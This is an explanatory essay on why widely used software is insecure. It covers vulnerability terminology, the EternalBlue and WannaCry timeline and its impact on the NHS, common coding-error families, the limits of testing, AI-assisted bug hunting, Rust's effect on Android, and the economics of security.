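# Why widely used software is insecure, and how quickly known flaws can be exploited

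## The life of a software vulnerability

Commodity software is mass-produced or freely shared software that runs in the same form on very many machines. Examples include Windows, the Chrome browser, the website platform WordPress, and OpenSSL, a library that many servers use to encrypt their connections. A programmer's mistake is in every copy, so someone who learns to use it to attack one machine can usually attack a great many others. The maker can correct the mistake once for everybody, but the owners of all those machines still have to install the correction. In the meantime, anyone can study the correction to learn what was wrong. For more than two decades, researchers have been trying to measure how quickly attackers exploit such mistakes and how quickly defenders fix them.

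### The vocabulary

A bug is any error that makes a program do something its makers did not intend. Most bugs are a nuisance and no more: a photo viewer shows some pictures upside down. A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error that lets someone break a security rule. Suppose the viewer mishandles a damaged picture so badly that whoever made the picture can run commands on the computer of whoever opens it. That is a vulnerability even if nobody ever makes such a picture. (Definitions vary. The entry NIST's *vulnerability*, in the glossary of the US standards institute, collects more than a dozen of them, one of which is simply "the inability to withstand adversity". Several also cover weak security procedures, which no change to the code will cure.)

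An exploit is a program or an input that uses a vulnerability to gain something the attacker should not have. In the example, the exploit is the picture that installs spyware when someone opens it. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study of secret vulnerabilities, mentions that exploits can let attackers run their own code or act as an administrator, among other things. Running one's own code on another machine over a network is called remote code execution, and going from a restricted account to full control of a machine is called privilege escalation.

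A proof of concept only shows that someone can trigger the flaw, for example with a picture that crashes the program used to view it. Researchers routinely give these to software makers to show what needs fixing, as *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a guide from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, explains. Publishing one can make attacks more likely, but *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) finds only a loose link between public exploit code, which it treats as a measure of supply, and real attacks, which it treats as a measure of use. Many flaws with public exploit code are never attacked, and many attacks use unpublished code.

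A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. Here it would be a new version of the viewer that checks a picture before drawing it. Until a patch exists, users may have to rely on a workaround, such as switching off automatic previews.

A publicly known flaw normally gets an identifier with a year and a number, such as CVE-2017-0144, from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Software companies, open-source projects and research groups can all be authorized to assign these identifiers. The copy of the list used in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) held 418,263 records on 3 November 2026. The list undercounts the flaws people have found, because makers repair some without announcing them.

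The CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) score helps defenders decide which flaws to worry about. It rates severity from 0 to 10, based on how easily an attacker can use a flaw and how much damage follows. CVE-2017-0144, the Windows flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry attack, scores 8.8 under version 3 and 9.3 under version 2, according to *CVE-2017-0144* (2017), a page from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute. Neither score measures how likely an attack is. US agencies used the scores for years to decide what to patch first, but they no longer have to, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. A June 2026 directive (CISA, 2026) requires them to consider whether a machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers have already used the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control a successful attack gives.

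CISA's KEV catalogue lists known exploited vulnerabilities. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy. Failed attempts count as exploitation, even against a honeypot (a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract attackers), but scans for vulnerable machines and proofs of concept do not. The catalogue had 1,766 entries on 3 November 2026, or about one for every 237 records on the CVE list. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy combined it with other catalogues and reported sightings of attacks and found 3,758 flaws, which is still under one per cent of CVE records. The true share must be higher by some unknown amount, because some attacks go unnoticed.

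A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers know or use before a patch is available. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that targeted industrial control systems, used four. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched data from 11 million computers for early traces of attacks and reported that another piece of malware had used one of the four for more than two years before its disclosure in July 2010. They count a flaw as a zero-day only until it is publicly disclosed, so a flaw announced before a patch exists is still a zero-day by the first definition but not by theirs. An n-day is a vulnerability that is already public or already has a patch, but is still present on machines that nobody has updated. The photo viewer's flaw is an n-day on the laptop of anyone who has been postponing the update for a month.

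### From coding error to installed patch

In the tidy version of the story, events come in this order:

1. A programmer writes the flaw into the product, and the maker ships it.
2. Someone finds it. This may be an outside researcher, the maker's own staff or an attacker.
3. The finder reports it to the maker. The two often agree on an embargo, which means that they keep the flaw secret until the patch is out.
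4. The maker writes a patch.
5. The maker publishes the patch, usually with an advisory that describes the flaw in general terms.
6. Someone builds an exploit.
7. The first attack takes place.
8. Owners install the patch, machine by machine. The flaw remains a threat until the last of them has done so.

Bilge and Dumitras warn that the events in their own version of this timeline "do not always occur in this order". Only a few steps have to come in sequence. The maker must learn of a flaw before it can deliberately repair it, and a patch must exist before anyone can install it. Attackers can become involved at any point after the first step, and outsiders can seldom establish whether attackers or the maker found the flaw first.

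A fix usually comes before public disclosure. Of 312 cases in *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024), the fix came first in 268 and the disclosure in 19, while seven had no fix. Disclosure seems to come first more often for flaws in Java packages. In *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026), 106 flaws, somewhat under a fifth of the sample, entered the US National Vulnerability Database before a fixed release existed. In some of these cases, the developers had corrected the source code but had not yet released a version containing the correction. In 13 cases, the database entry came before the report, the fix and the release.

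Developers sometimes make a silent fix, correcting a flaw without mentioning that it affects security. Users have no reason to hurry, so they get the fix whenever they next update. An attacker who reads the change closely may realize that it fixes a security flaw.

### Where the clock starts

A claim about how quickly attackers exploit a flaw means little without a starting event, which may be the flaw's discovery, the release of a patch or public disclosure. Suppose a researcher finds a flaw on 1 January, the maker releases a patch without comment on 1 April and publishes an advisory on 8 April, and the first attack comes on 10 April. By then, someone has known of the flaw for 99 days, and a careful owner has had nine days to install the patch, but the attack comes only two days after the public announcement.

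Discovery is the hardest of these dates to get. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy had a discovery date for 362 of the 3,758 flaws they studied. All but one of those dates came from Red Hat, a Linux distributor, which had recorded the day it learned of each flaw. They could not find the date on which the maker received a report for any of the 3,758. Disclosure dates are much easier to get (98 per cent of the flaws had one), but a disclosure can happen in several steps, and anyone measuring in hours has to choose one of them. When the Apache James mail server got a security fix in October 2017, the repaired package appeared on the 19th, the project announced it at 23:14 that evening, and the release on the code-hosting site GitHub came just before six the next morning.

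Three intervals matter most. The interval from discovery to exploit runs from when someone finds the flaw to when someone has a working exploit for it. The time to exploit runs from disclosure, or from patch release, to the first known attack, and is negative if the attack came first. The patch gap runs from when a fix becomes visible to outsiders to when it is installed on the machines that need it. Because owners install patches at very different speeds, people who study a whole population of machines often report the patching half-life, which is the time it takes for half of the machines still vulnerable to get the patch.

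Bonhomme and Dulaunoy define each of their measures by exactly one starting event and one ending event. If the starting event changes whenever a date is missing, the values are no longer comparable. They also do not average positive and negative intervals together, because the result would describe neither the zero-days nor the n-days. The end date can be as unreliable as the start date. Of the 3,756 exploitation dates they assembled, 2,401 are days on which a catalogue listed the flaw, and the attacks may have begun years before.

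### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in SMBv1, an old Windows protocol for sharing files over a network. An attacker could run code remotely on a vulnerable machine by sending it specially crafted messages. The US National Security Agency is usually said to have developed the exploit for its own use, and the unsigned web page *CVE-2017-0144* repeats this account. When the agency found the flaw is not publicly known. The flaw was old enough to affect Windows XP, which went on sale in 2001.

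Microsoft released the patch on 14 March 2017. Its notice, *MS17-010* (2017), listed remote code execution as the most severe possible consequence. Two days later US-CERT, the US government's warning service, urged everyone to apply the patch (*Microsoft SMBv1 Vulnerability*, 2017). On 17 March NHS Digital, which looked after IT for England's health service, asked hospitals to do the same. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the stolen exploit, so anyone could attack an unpatched machine without the skill to build an exploit themselves. NHS Digital repeated its alert on 28 April.

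WannaCry struck on 12 May, 59 days after the patch. It was both ransomware, which locks a computer and demands money to unlock it, and a worm, which spreads from machine to machine by itself. It exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that organisations use to share files internally, so large office networks were badly affected. It infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), an inquiry by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

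In England the attack disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other health services. WannaCry locked 34 trusts out of devices. The other 46 had no reported infection, but many shut down email and other systems as a precaution, or lost access to records they shared with an infected neighbour. Staff went back to pen and paper. Five hospitals had to send emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at about 19,494, based on the normal ratio of follow-up visits to first visits. At least 139 patients lost an appointment for an urgent cancer referral. NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients. The disruption could have been much worse if a security researcher had not activated a kill switch on the first evening, after which the worm stopped locking machines.

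Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported and had already patched, so on those machines the flaw was an n-day. About five per cent of the health service's equipment still ran Windows XP. Microsoft had stopped publishing patches for XP and released one for this flaw only after the attack, so on XP machines it was a zero-day by the definition above. Some of these machines were MRI scanners with XP built in, which hospitals could not update themselves. Hospitals could have disconnected the scanners from the network, but this would have meant more work by hand.

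The 59 days run from the patch to the worm, and other clocks give very different answers. Counting from the leak, attackers took about a month. Counting from the patch to the first use of EternalBlue by anyone, the figure may well be negative, if the agency that built the exploit used it before March 2017. Someone who took the flaw's KEV listing for the date of the first attack would be wildly off in the other direction. CISA started the catalogue only in November 2021 and added this flaw on 10 February 2022, as MITRE's *CVE-2017-0144* (2017), the official CVE record, shows. That would make the time to exploit 1,794 days. (The same record contains an assessment by CISA from 2025 that marks the flaw as not automatable, which is a strange label for one that carried a worm around the world.)

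The whole health service had been warned, but NHS Digital could not make hospitals act on its alerts, and the Department of Health had no formal way of checking whether they had. Before the attack, NHS Digital had inspected cyber-security on site at 88 trusts, and none had passed. Patching sped up once the worm began to spread. By the evening of Sunday 14 May, two days into the attack, 3,486 GP practices, or 44 per cent, had applied the necessary patches.

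## How ordinary coding errors become exploitable flaws

The Windows flaw behind WannaCry was caused by a miscalculated size. Windows set aside too little memory for some data arriving over the network, and the excess overwrote adjacent memory. Such mistakes are common, and worms have used them to spread since at least 1988. The mistake is small, and it isn't obvious why it should let a stranger run programs on a hospital's computer.

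### From a wrong length to control of the machine

A running program keeps everything it works with in memory, a long row of numbered bytes. Some bytes hold text or pictures, and others hold addresses that determine which instruction the processor will run next. For instance, when a program calls a subroutine, it stores the address where it should resume afterwards. On most computers, nothing about a byte shows whether it is part of someone's name or part of one of these addresses.

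Suppose a server receives messages that each begin with a number giving the message's length. The programmer expects short messages and writes this:

```
n = the length given at the start of the message
reserve 64 bytes of memory
copy n bytes of the message into the reserved space
```

The server works for years, because ordinary messages never exceed 64 bytes. Then a stranger sends one of 200 bytes:

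1. The program reserves 64 bytes, as always. (Programmers call such a space a buffer.)
2. It copies all 200 bytes. The first 64 fill the buffer, and the other 136 overwrite the memory after it.
3. A stored return address happens to lie in that memory. In its place there is now a number that the stranger wrote into the message.
4. The subroutine ends, and the processor carries on from that number as if it were the right address.
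5. The stranger has picked a number that leads to instructions of their choosing, and these run with all the server's permissions.

If the attacker chooses the wrong address, the program crashes, and many proofs of concept go no further than that. Operating systems make the right address harder to find, for example by randomizing addresses each time a program starts. But the original mistake is just one missing line of code that would reject the message if n is more than 64.

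The same omission can leak data. If a program sends back n bytes of a message that is shorter than that, the rest comes from neighbouring memory, which may hold passwords or encryption keys. Heartbleed, a flaw disclosed in OpenSSL in 2014, worked this way.

Programmers usually write length checks, but a check can be slightly wrong. A program that stores lengths in 16 bits can count to 65,535, then starts again at zero. If it adds 10 to a claimed length of 65,535, it gets 9, which is small enough to pass the length check.

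The check may also be in the wrong place. *Getting LLMs drunk to find remote Linux kernel OOB writes* describes two flaws from 2026 in ksmbd, a Linux service for the kind of file sharing that WannaCry attacked in Windows. A client can pack several operations into one request. The first operation may legitimately use almost all the space reserved for the reply, and the next then adds data without checking how much room is left. An attacker can trigger either flaw over the network without logging in if the server has a folder open to guests.

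*Look Here, Then Decide* (De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an even smaller slip in cJSON, a library that reads a common data format. One of its functions converts a list position from text into a number. It should stop at the first character that is not a digit, which is any character before "0" or after "9" in the computer's character table. But the test for "after 9" always checked the first character instead of the current one, so if the text began with a digit, later letters passed as digits too. Because "a" comes 49 places after "0", the function treated it as a digit worth 49 and could produce a position far beyond the end of the list. The repair changed a single term in one line of code.

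All of these errors access memory outside the intended bounds, but a program can also access memory too late, an error programmers call use after free. The program releases a piece of memory but keeps its address and later uses it again. By then an attacker may have put their own data there, which the program treats as its own. If the old contents included the address of an instruction, the attacker has the same influence over what runs next as in the 200-byte example.

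Errors of both kinds are called *memory-safety flaws*. They persist mainly because so much software is written in C and C++, which give programmers direct control of memory for speed. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) explains that neither language automatically checks whether an address lies inside the buffer or whether the memory behind it is still in use. Java, Python and Go prevent most of these errors by checking bounds as the program runs and freeing unused memory automatically.

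### Flaws that leave memory intact

Many flaws have nothing to do with memory. Here is a function on a website:

```
function reset_password(account, new_password):
    find the account
    store new_password
```

A function that resets passwords can run exactly as written and still be unsafe because it works for anyone who calls it. The programmer may have assumed that only the "forgotten password" page would call it, and that this page had already checked who was asking. A stranger who calls the function directly can take over any account. The exploit works every time because the attacker doesn't need to overrun a buffer or guess an address, and rewriting the function in a safer language would not fix the flaw. The function lacks authentication, which is a check of who the visitor is. A closely related error is to check who someone is but not whether they may do what they are asking, which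 is called authorization.

Programs often build commands for other programs by inserting text from a visitor, for example "find the customer whose name is" followed by whatever the visitor typed. If the visitor types punctuation that ends the name and then adds an instruction, the database processes that instruction as if the programmer had written it. This attack is called SQL injection when it targets a database and command injection when it targets the operating system. In cross-site scripting, the visitor's text ends up on a web page and runs as code in another visitor's browser.

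Programs pack complex objects into a string of bytes to store or send them, and unpack them later. This unpacking, called deserialization, is unsafe when the bytes come from an untrusted source, because whoever supplies them decides what objects the program builds, and in some languages building certain objects runs code.

A race condition is an error that depends on timing. For example, a program may check that a file is harmless, but somebody may swap the file before the program opens it. Races can also cause memory-safety flaws. In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan, working with OpenAI's o3 model, found one in how ksmbd handles logoffs. One thread (a sequence of instructions that runs alongside others) could free an object while another thread could still access it, according to Beebom's *OpenAI's o3 AI Found a Zero-Day Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel*.

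### Which families matter most

Which coding errors rank as most dangerous depends heavily on whether one counts all reported flaws or only those that attackers use. MITRE, the non-profit organisation behind the CVE list, also keeps a catalogue of error types called CWE, which contained 956 weaknesses as of October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). Each year it ranks them by how many CVE records they account for and how severe those flaws are. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) draws on 39,080 records. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* applies the same scoring to 182 flaws from June 2024 to June 2025, all of them in CISA's KEV catalogue of exploited flaws.

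| Weakness | Rank among all reported flaws | Rank among exploited flaws | Number of exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 | 7 |
| SQL injection | 2 | below 10 | 4 |
| Missing authorization | 4 | below 10 | 0 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 5 | 3 | 12 |
| Use after free | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| Operating-system command injection | 9 | 1 | 20 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 15 | 5 | 11 |
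| Missing authentication | 21 | 4 | 11 |

Attackers seem to prefer flaws that let them run code or gain access directly. Cross-site scripting ranks first on the general list because it is so common on websites, but it usually gives an attacker access to one visitor's session rather than to the server. Neither list has a separate entry for race conditions.

Memory-safety flaws make up a larger share of exploited vulnerabilities than of published ones. They account for 17.3 per cent of the 160,876 vulnerabilities published from January 2024 to September 2026, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, against 13.9 per cent for SQL, command and code injection together. Of the 104 exploited flaws that fall into MITRE's top ten types, 32 involve memory safety and 34 involve injection, or about a third each. The memory-safety share is higher still among vulnerabilities exploited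 in zero-day attacks, at 75 per cent according to a 2024 Google estimate cited in *CHERI under Fault Injection*. *Zero Day Attacks* (2026), which examines 892 zero-day records from 2006 to 2025, also reports a large proportion of memory corruption.

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), from a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, ranks broken access control first, injection fifth and authentication failures seventh. The percentages behind the ranking are hard to rely on, because Resilient Cyber's *The OWASP Top 10 Gets Modernized* quotes both 3.73 per cent and 100 per cent of tested applications for broken access control.

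There are also reasons to doubt MITRE's exact ranks. In 2025 MITRE stopped counting narrow error types as part of broader ones. One type has 219 records under the new method but would have had 633 with its subtypes included, according to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025). The same change brought three kinds of buffer overflow onto the list that year. The labels are also sometimes wrong. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) describes a flaw that the US National Vulnerability Database filed under missing authentication, although the program did authenticate its users, but badly. The zero for missing authorization does not show that nobody exploits such flaws. An attacker's request for someone else's records looks normal, and MITRE warns that defenders may not notice it.

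### Why testing misses them

A test usually checks that a program does the right thing with the inputs its makers expect, while an attacker looks for inputs that nobody expected. The faulty cJSON function could pass even careful tests. A careful tester would try ordinary numbers, which the function handles correctly, and a word, which it rejects because the first character is a letter. The error appears only when a digit is followed by a character that comes after "9" in the character table.

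Testing every possible case is impossible. Ten bytes of input can take 2^80 (about 1.2 × 10^24) different values, and a computer that tried a billion of them every second would take 38 million years. Programs also keep track of what happened earlier. Forty independent on/off settings give about 1.1 trillion combinations, and the error may appear in only a few of them.

No procedure can examine the code of every program, without running it, and correctly decide whether it ever writes outside a buffer. People often cite Rice's theorem here, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. It states that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what programs compute, then no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Writing outside a buffer is strictly a property of how a program runs, not of what it computes, but a similar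 argument applies. Suppose a perfect checker existed. Given any program P, we could build a second program that runs P in a safe simulation and, if P finishes, writes one byte outside a buffer. The second program is unsafe exactly when P finishes, so we could use the checker to decide whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

People sometimes take this to mean that nobody can ever prove software secure, which does not follow. The theorem rules out a checker that is always right about *every* program. It leaves people free to prove that one particular program is safe, which is what formal verification does. It also leaves room for a checker that is allowed to answer "don't know", or one that rejects some safe programs along with all the unsafe ones. (Nor does the theorem strictly apply to real computers, since their memory is finite, although that is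 no help when the number of states is astronomical.)

The tools people use fall well short of what the theorem allows. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026) surveyed 246 static analysers, programs that inspect source code without running it, and found that each detects 2.75 types of weakness on average. They can also be noisy. De Wachter and colleagues ran one such tool, Opengrep, on OpenSSL and got 554 warnings, 468 of them from a single rule about wiping memory. They did not check how many of the rest were real.

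Fuzzing has probably found more memory-safety flaws than any other kind of testing. A fuzzer automatically runs a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs. Better fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and alter it further to get deeper into the program. A detector stops the program as soon as it accesses memory it should not. Fuzzing suits code that reads files or network messages, because each test takes a fraction of a second and a crash is a clear sign of a fault.

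Fuzzing can miss errors, though. If a program requires a particular four-byte value before it continues, a purely random input has about one chance in 4.3 billion of getting past, although good fuzzers have ways around this. An error may appear only after a long series of valid steps, under a rarely used setting, or when two threads interfere with each other at a particular moment. A fuzzer can also run a faulty line of code without supplying the one value that makes it fail. It will normally miss a logic flaw, such as a password function that lets a stranger into someone's account, because nothing crashes.

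Much software is not fuzzed systematically. OSS-Fuzz, a free service from Google, continuously fuzzes about a thousand open-source projects. De Wachter and colleagues listed 4,245 widely distributed C and C++ projects and found only 311 of them, or 7.3 per cent, on OSS-Fuzz, though some of the others may have private fuzzing arrangements. Their own search of more than 4,000 projects confirmed 187 memory-safety flaws. Each flaw crashed a test program, but they do not claim that an attacker could reach every one through the finished product. They found none in the most heavily fuzzed code they searched, which is some evidence that fuzzing works where people do it. However, their search can miss many flaws. In a trial on 75 known flaws, it put the faulty function among a project's top 25 candidates only 21 per cent of the time.

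Other searches have found flaws in highly regarded software. The AI company Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview model found many flaws that were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system best known for its security.

### How many flaws to expect

Multiplying a large product's size by a few assumed rates gives a rough estimate of how many exploitable flaws it contains. A product with 10 million lines of code and one undiscovered defect per 1,000 lines would have 10,000 defects. If 5 per cent of those affect security, and an attacker could exploit a tenth of the resulting 500, the product would have 50 exploitable flaws. Every input is an assumption, and doubling any one of them doubles the estimate.

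| Case | Defects per 1,000 lines | Share that affect security | Share of those that are exploitable | Exploitable flaws in 10 million lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 | 2% | 5% | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | 5% | 10% | 50 |
| High | 5 | 10% | 30% | 1,500 |

The three guesses are unlikely to be all too low or all too high. If each could be off by a factor of three in either direction, and the errors are independent, the combined uncertainty is a factor of about 6.7 (three to the power of the square root of three), which gives a range of roughly 7 to 335. The figure of 50 is therefore accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Still, an attacker needs only one flaw, and even the low end of the range is about seven.

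One defect per 1,000 lines is a conventional round number for released software. The kernel of Linux, the core of the operating system, has more than 40 million lines, and the middle case predicts 200 exploitable flaws in a program of that size. In October 2026, OpenAI ran AI agents over the kernel. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), OpenAI claims to have found 948 such flaws, each with a working exploit that gives an ordinary user administrator rights. The agents had examined only about 7 per cent of the code, so the true total is presumably higher. It cannot be estimated by scaling up 948 in proportion, because the agents had chosen that 7 per cent as code that ordinary users can reach and that matters for security.

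The count comes from OpenAI itself, whose staff say they review every exploit and patch before sending it on. There is some outside support for it: within ten days the kernel's maintainers had patched 61 of the flaws. The run also suggests which assumption was too low. The agents managed to reproduce 1,724 suspected bugs and ended up with 948 distinct exploitable flaws, which is more than half and not a tenth. (The agents had already filtered for bugs that looked relevant to security, and an attacker who has an account on the machine has an easier job than one who is attacking over the network.)

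Counts like this depend at least as much on the searcher as on the software. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had produced 24 exploits of this type, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. The later count was about 40 times as high. The number of known flaws in a product is therefore only a lower bound, and the true number can be much higher.

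Google reports close to 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines in its older C and C++ code in Android (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). That is about 20 times the middle case's assumption of 50 security-relevant defects of all kinds per million lines. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Google's comes from historical data and probably includes flaws found and fixed over many years, whereas the estimate covers flaws present at one moment. Vander Stoep also does not explain how Google counted. But neither Google's data nor OpenAI's gives any reason to think that 50 is too high for software of this kind.

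### What a change of language achieves

Switching from C and C++, which allow these errors, to languages that prevent them ought to help. The case for doing so long rested on two figures. In 2019 Microsoft stated that about 70 per cent of the vulnerabilities to which it assigned a CVE each year were memory-safety issues. Google's Chrome team gave the same share for its high-severity security bugs, based on 912 since 2015. The Android Open Source Project's undated page *Memory safety* says such bugs have been the top contributor to Android's vulnerabilities since the first release. These figures show how large the problem was in code written mostly in C and C++, but not how much of it another language would remove.

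Android's experience since then is closer to a test. Google began writing new parts of the system in Rust and left most of the old code in place. Rust gives programmers much the same control as C++, but its compiler builds a program only if it can establish that memory use is safe. Memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). In 2025 they made up less than 20 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, as Vander Stoep reports. The absolute numbers matter because the share could also have fallen if other kinds of flaw had multiplied.

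Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, and describes this as a more than thousandfold reduction compared with C and C++. This figure rests on a single flaw in about 5 million lines, but the difference remains large even after allowing for such a small count. With one observed flaw, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 5.6 flaws, or 1.1 per million lines, and the C and C++ density of 1,000 per million is still some 900 times that.

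Differences other than language may explain part of the gap between the two densities. Researchers and attackers have had many years to find flaws in the old C++ code, and much less time to look for them in the Rust. Nobody assigned components to languages at random, and programmers writing new code in 2024 have better tools and habits than their predecessors had in 2010. Google controlled for some of these differences when it measured how often developers had to undo changes to code. It compared changes of similar size, written by overlapping groups of developers, and found that they undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. This is good evidence that Rust changes cause fewer problems in general, but the density figures have no such controls. It seems safe to conclude that Rust prevents the great majority of memory-safety flaws in new code, but it is much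 less certain whether it reduces them by a factor of 1,000 or 100.

The single Rust flaw was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library that reads images, and Google caught it before any public release. It occurred in unsafe Rust, where the programmer has switched off some of the language's checks, usually to work with hardware or code written in other languages. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust is of this kind. Even if the flaw had shipped, attackers could not have used it on phones with Android's standard memory allocator. The allocator places forbidden zones around large blocks of memory, so the overflow would have caused a crash.

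Rust's memory checks don't prevent the other families of flaws. A programmer can forget a password check or insert untrusted input into a command as easily in Rust as in C. More than 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities reported in Android in 2025 were unrelated to memory safety.

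## Why flaws stay in widely used software for years

Programmers have long known how to prevent many of the errors described above. Software makers still release products with these errors and leave them in place for years, largely because the people who could remove them gain little by doing so.

### Who pays for insecure software

In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that insecurity is at least as much a matter of incentives as of technology. One of his reasons is that buyers cannot see how secure a program is. Suppose a secure program costs £90 a copy to supply and is worth £100 to a buyer, while an insecure one costs £40 and is worth £50. A buyer who cannot tell them apart, and thinks each equally likely, will pay at most £75. The maker of the secure program would lose £15 on every copy, so it cuts corners or leaves the market.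 (The economist George Akerlof described this effect in 1970, using second-hand cars.)

Software makers also have good reason to hurry. Software is expensive to write and almost free to copy, people want the program their colleagues use, and switching later is inconvenient. One product, often an early one, tends to dominate such markets, so a maker that spends an extra year on security may find that customers have already chosen a competitor. The maker also needs other companies to write programs for its platform, and strict security rules make their work harder. Anderson thought it quite rational to ship early and fix the security in a later version.

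The maker rarely pays for the harm. Software licences usually disclaim liability, and in England the harm from WannaCry fell on hospitals and patients. Anderson's best evidence came from cash machines. American banks had to refund a disputed withdrawal unless they could show that the customer was wrong, whereas in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The American banks spent less on security and suffered less fraud. This compares only a few countries, which differed in other ways too, but it is what one would expect if people take more care to prevent losses they have to pay for.

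Free software has a similar problem, because everyone can use it without paying for its upkeep. When researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL in 2014, a large share of the world's secure websites relied on the software, but the project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

Some insecurity is still worth accepting. Most known flaws are never seen in an attack, and users benefit from getting useful software early. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) shows that, under two broad families of assumptions about how spending reduces risk, a firm should spend no more on protection than 1/e (about 37 per cent) of the loss it would otherwise expect. A firm that expects to lose £1 million a year should spend at most about £370,000 and accept the remaining risk.

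The efficiency argument assumes that whoever decides on the spending also bears the loss. If customers bear nine-tenths of a £1 million expected loss, the maker's share is £100,000, and it has no reason to spend more than about £37,000. The argument is a good reason not to aim for zero flaws, but it doesn't show that the present number is close to right.

The European Union has begun to shift some of the cost to makers. From 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, will require makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The main duties start on 11 December 2027, when makers will have to sell products without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide free security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover. The Act largely exempts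 volunteers who give their code away.

Under a separate EU directive, software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026 counts as a product in liability law. People can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost private data without proving that the maker was negligent. Businesses cannot claim for their own losses under the directive. In late 2026, European law requires companies to report exploited flaws but does not yet require them to ship safer software.

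### One exploit for many machines

A flaw in Windows is far more valuable to an attacker than one in a single company's payroll program, because many computers run identical copies of Windows. Products from different makers also share parts. In an audit by the software company Black Duck, quoted by Resilient Cyber, 97 per cent of commercial codebases contained open-source components, though the audited codebases were not a random sample. In December 2021, a flaw in Log4j, a Java library that records what a program is doing, exposed a huge range of products. Many owners did not know they had Log4j because it came inside other products.

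In September 2003, Dan Geer and six other security specialists compared the world's reliance on Windows to a field planted with a single crop. Their report, *CyberInsecurity*, argued that one exploit could bring down most of the world's computers at once because nearly all of them ran Windows. It also accused Microsoft of tying its products together so that customers could not easily leave, and called on governments to make sure that critical services did not all depend on one system. A trade association that included competitors of Microsoft published the report. Within days, Geer lost his job at @stake, a security company that worked for Microsoft.

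Suppose every operating system has a 10 per cent chance each year of being hit by a devastating worm. If all hospitals run the same system, the chance of losing all of them is 10 per cent. If half run one system and half another, and the worms are independent, that chance falls to 1 per cent, but the chance of losing half is 18 per cent. The average loss is a tenth of the hospitals either way, so using two systems helps only if losing every hospital is more than twice as bad as losing half. It probably is, because the hospitals that turned away emergency patients during WannaCry needed somewhere to send them.

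The same numbers support one of the main objections to using different systems. A single hospital that runs both has a 19 per cent chance of being hit by at least one worm, compared with 10 per cent if it runs only one. An attacker who needs only one way in has more to choose from, and the hospital has to patch both systems and find staff who understand them. The systems may also be less different than they look, because two operating systems that both use OpenSSL share its flaws.

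Another objection is that copies of the same product can be made to differ where it matters. Randomizing memory addresses does this with very little overhead, although it doesn't protect against a missing password check. A single popular product also attracts more scrutiny than five obscure ones, and its maker can repair every copy with one update. But updates can also cause widespread failures, as in July 2024, when a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. On balance, Geer and his colleagues seem right about the risk to society, but each organisation would have to pay for a remedy that mostly benefits others.

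### How long flaws live

OpenBSD is a good place to look for improvement, because its developers have long put security first and every change to its code is public. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter counted 140 flaws reported in OpenBSD between May 1998 and November 2005, treating closely related ones as a single flaw. They traced each by hand to the version that introduced it. Of these, 87 were already present in the May 1998 version, the first one they studied.

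It took at least 2.6 years for people to find half of those 87 flaws. The true median is longer, because the measurement starts in 1998 even for older flaws and excludes any that nobody found before the study ended. People found 55 of the 87 in the first three and a half years and 32 in the following four, roughly half the earlier rate. Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were looking, so declining interest might explain some of the slowdown.

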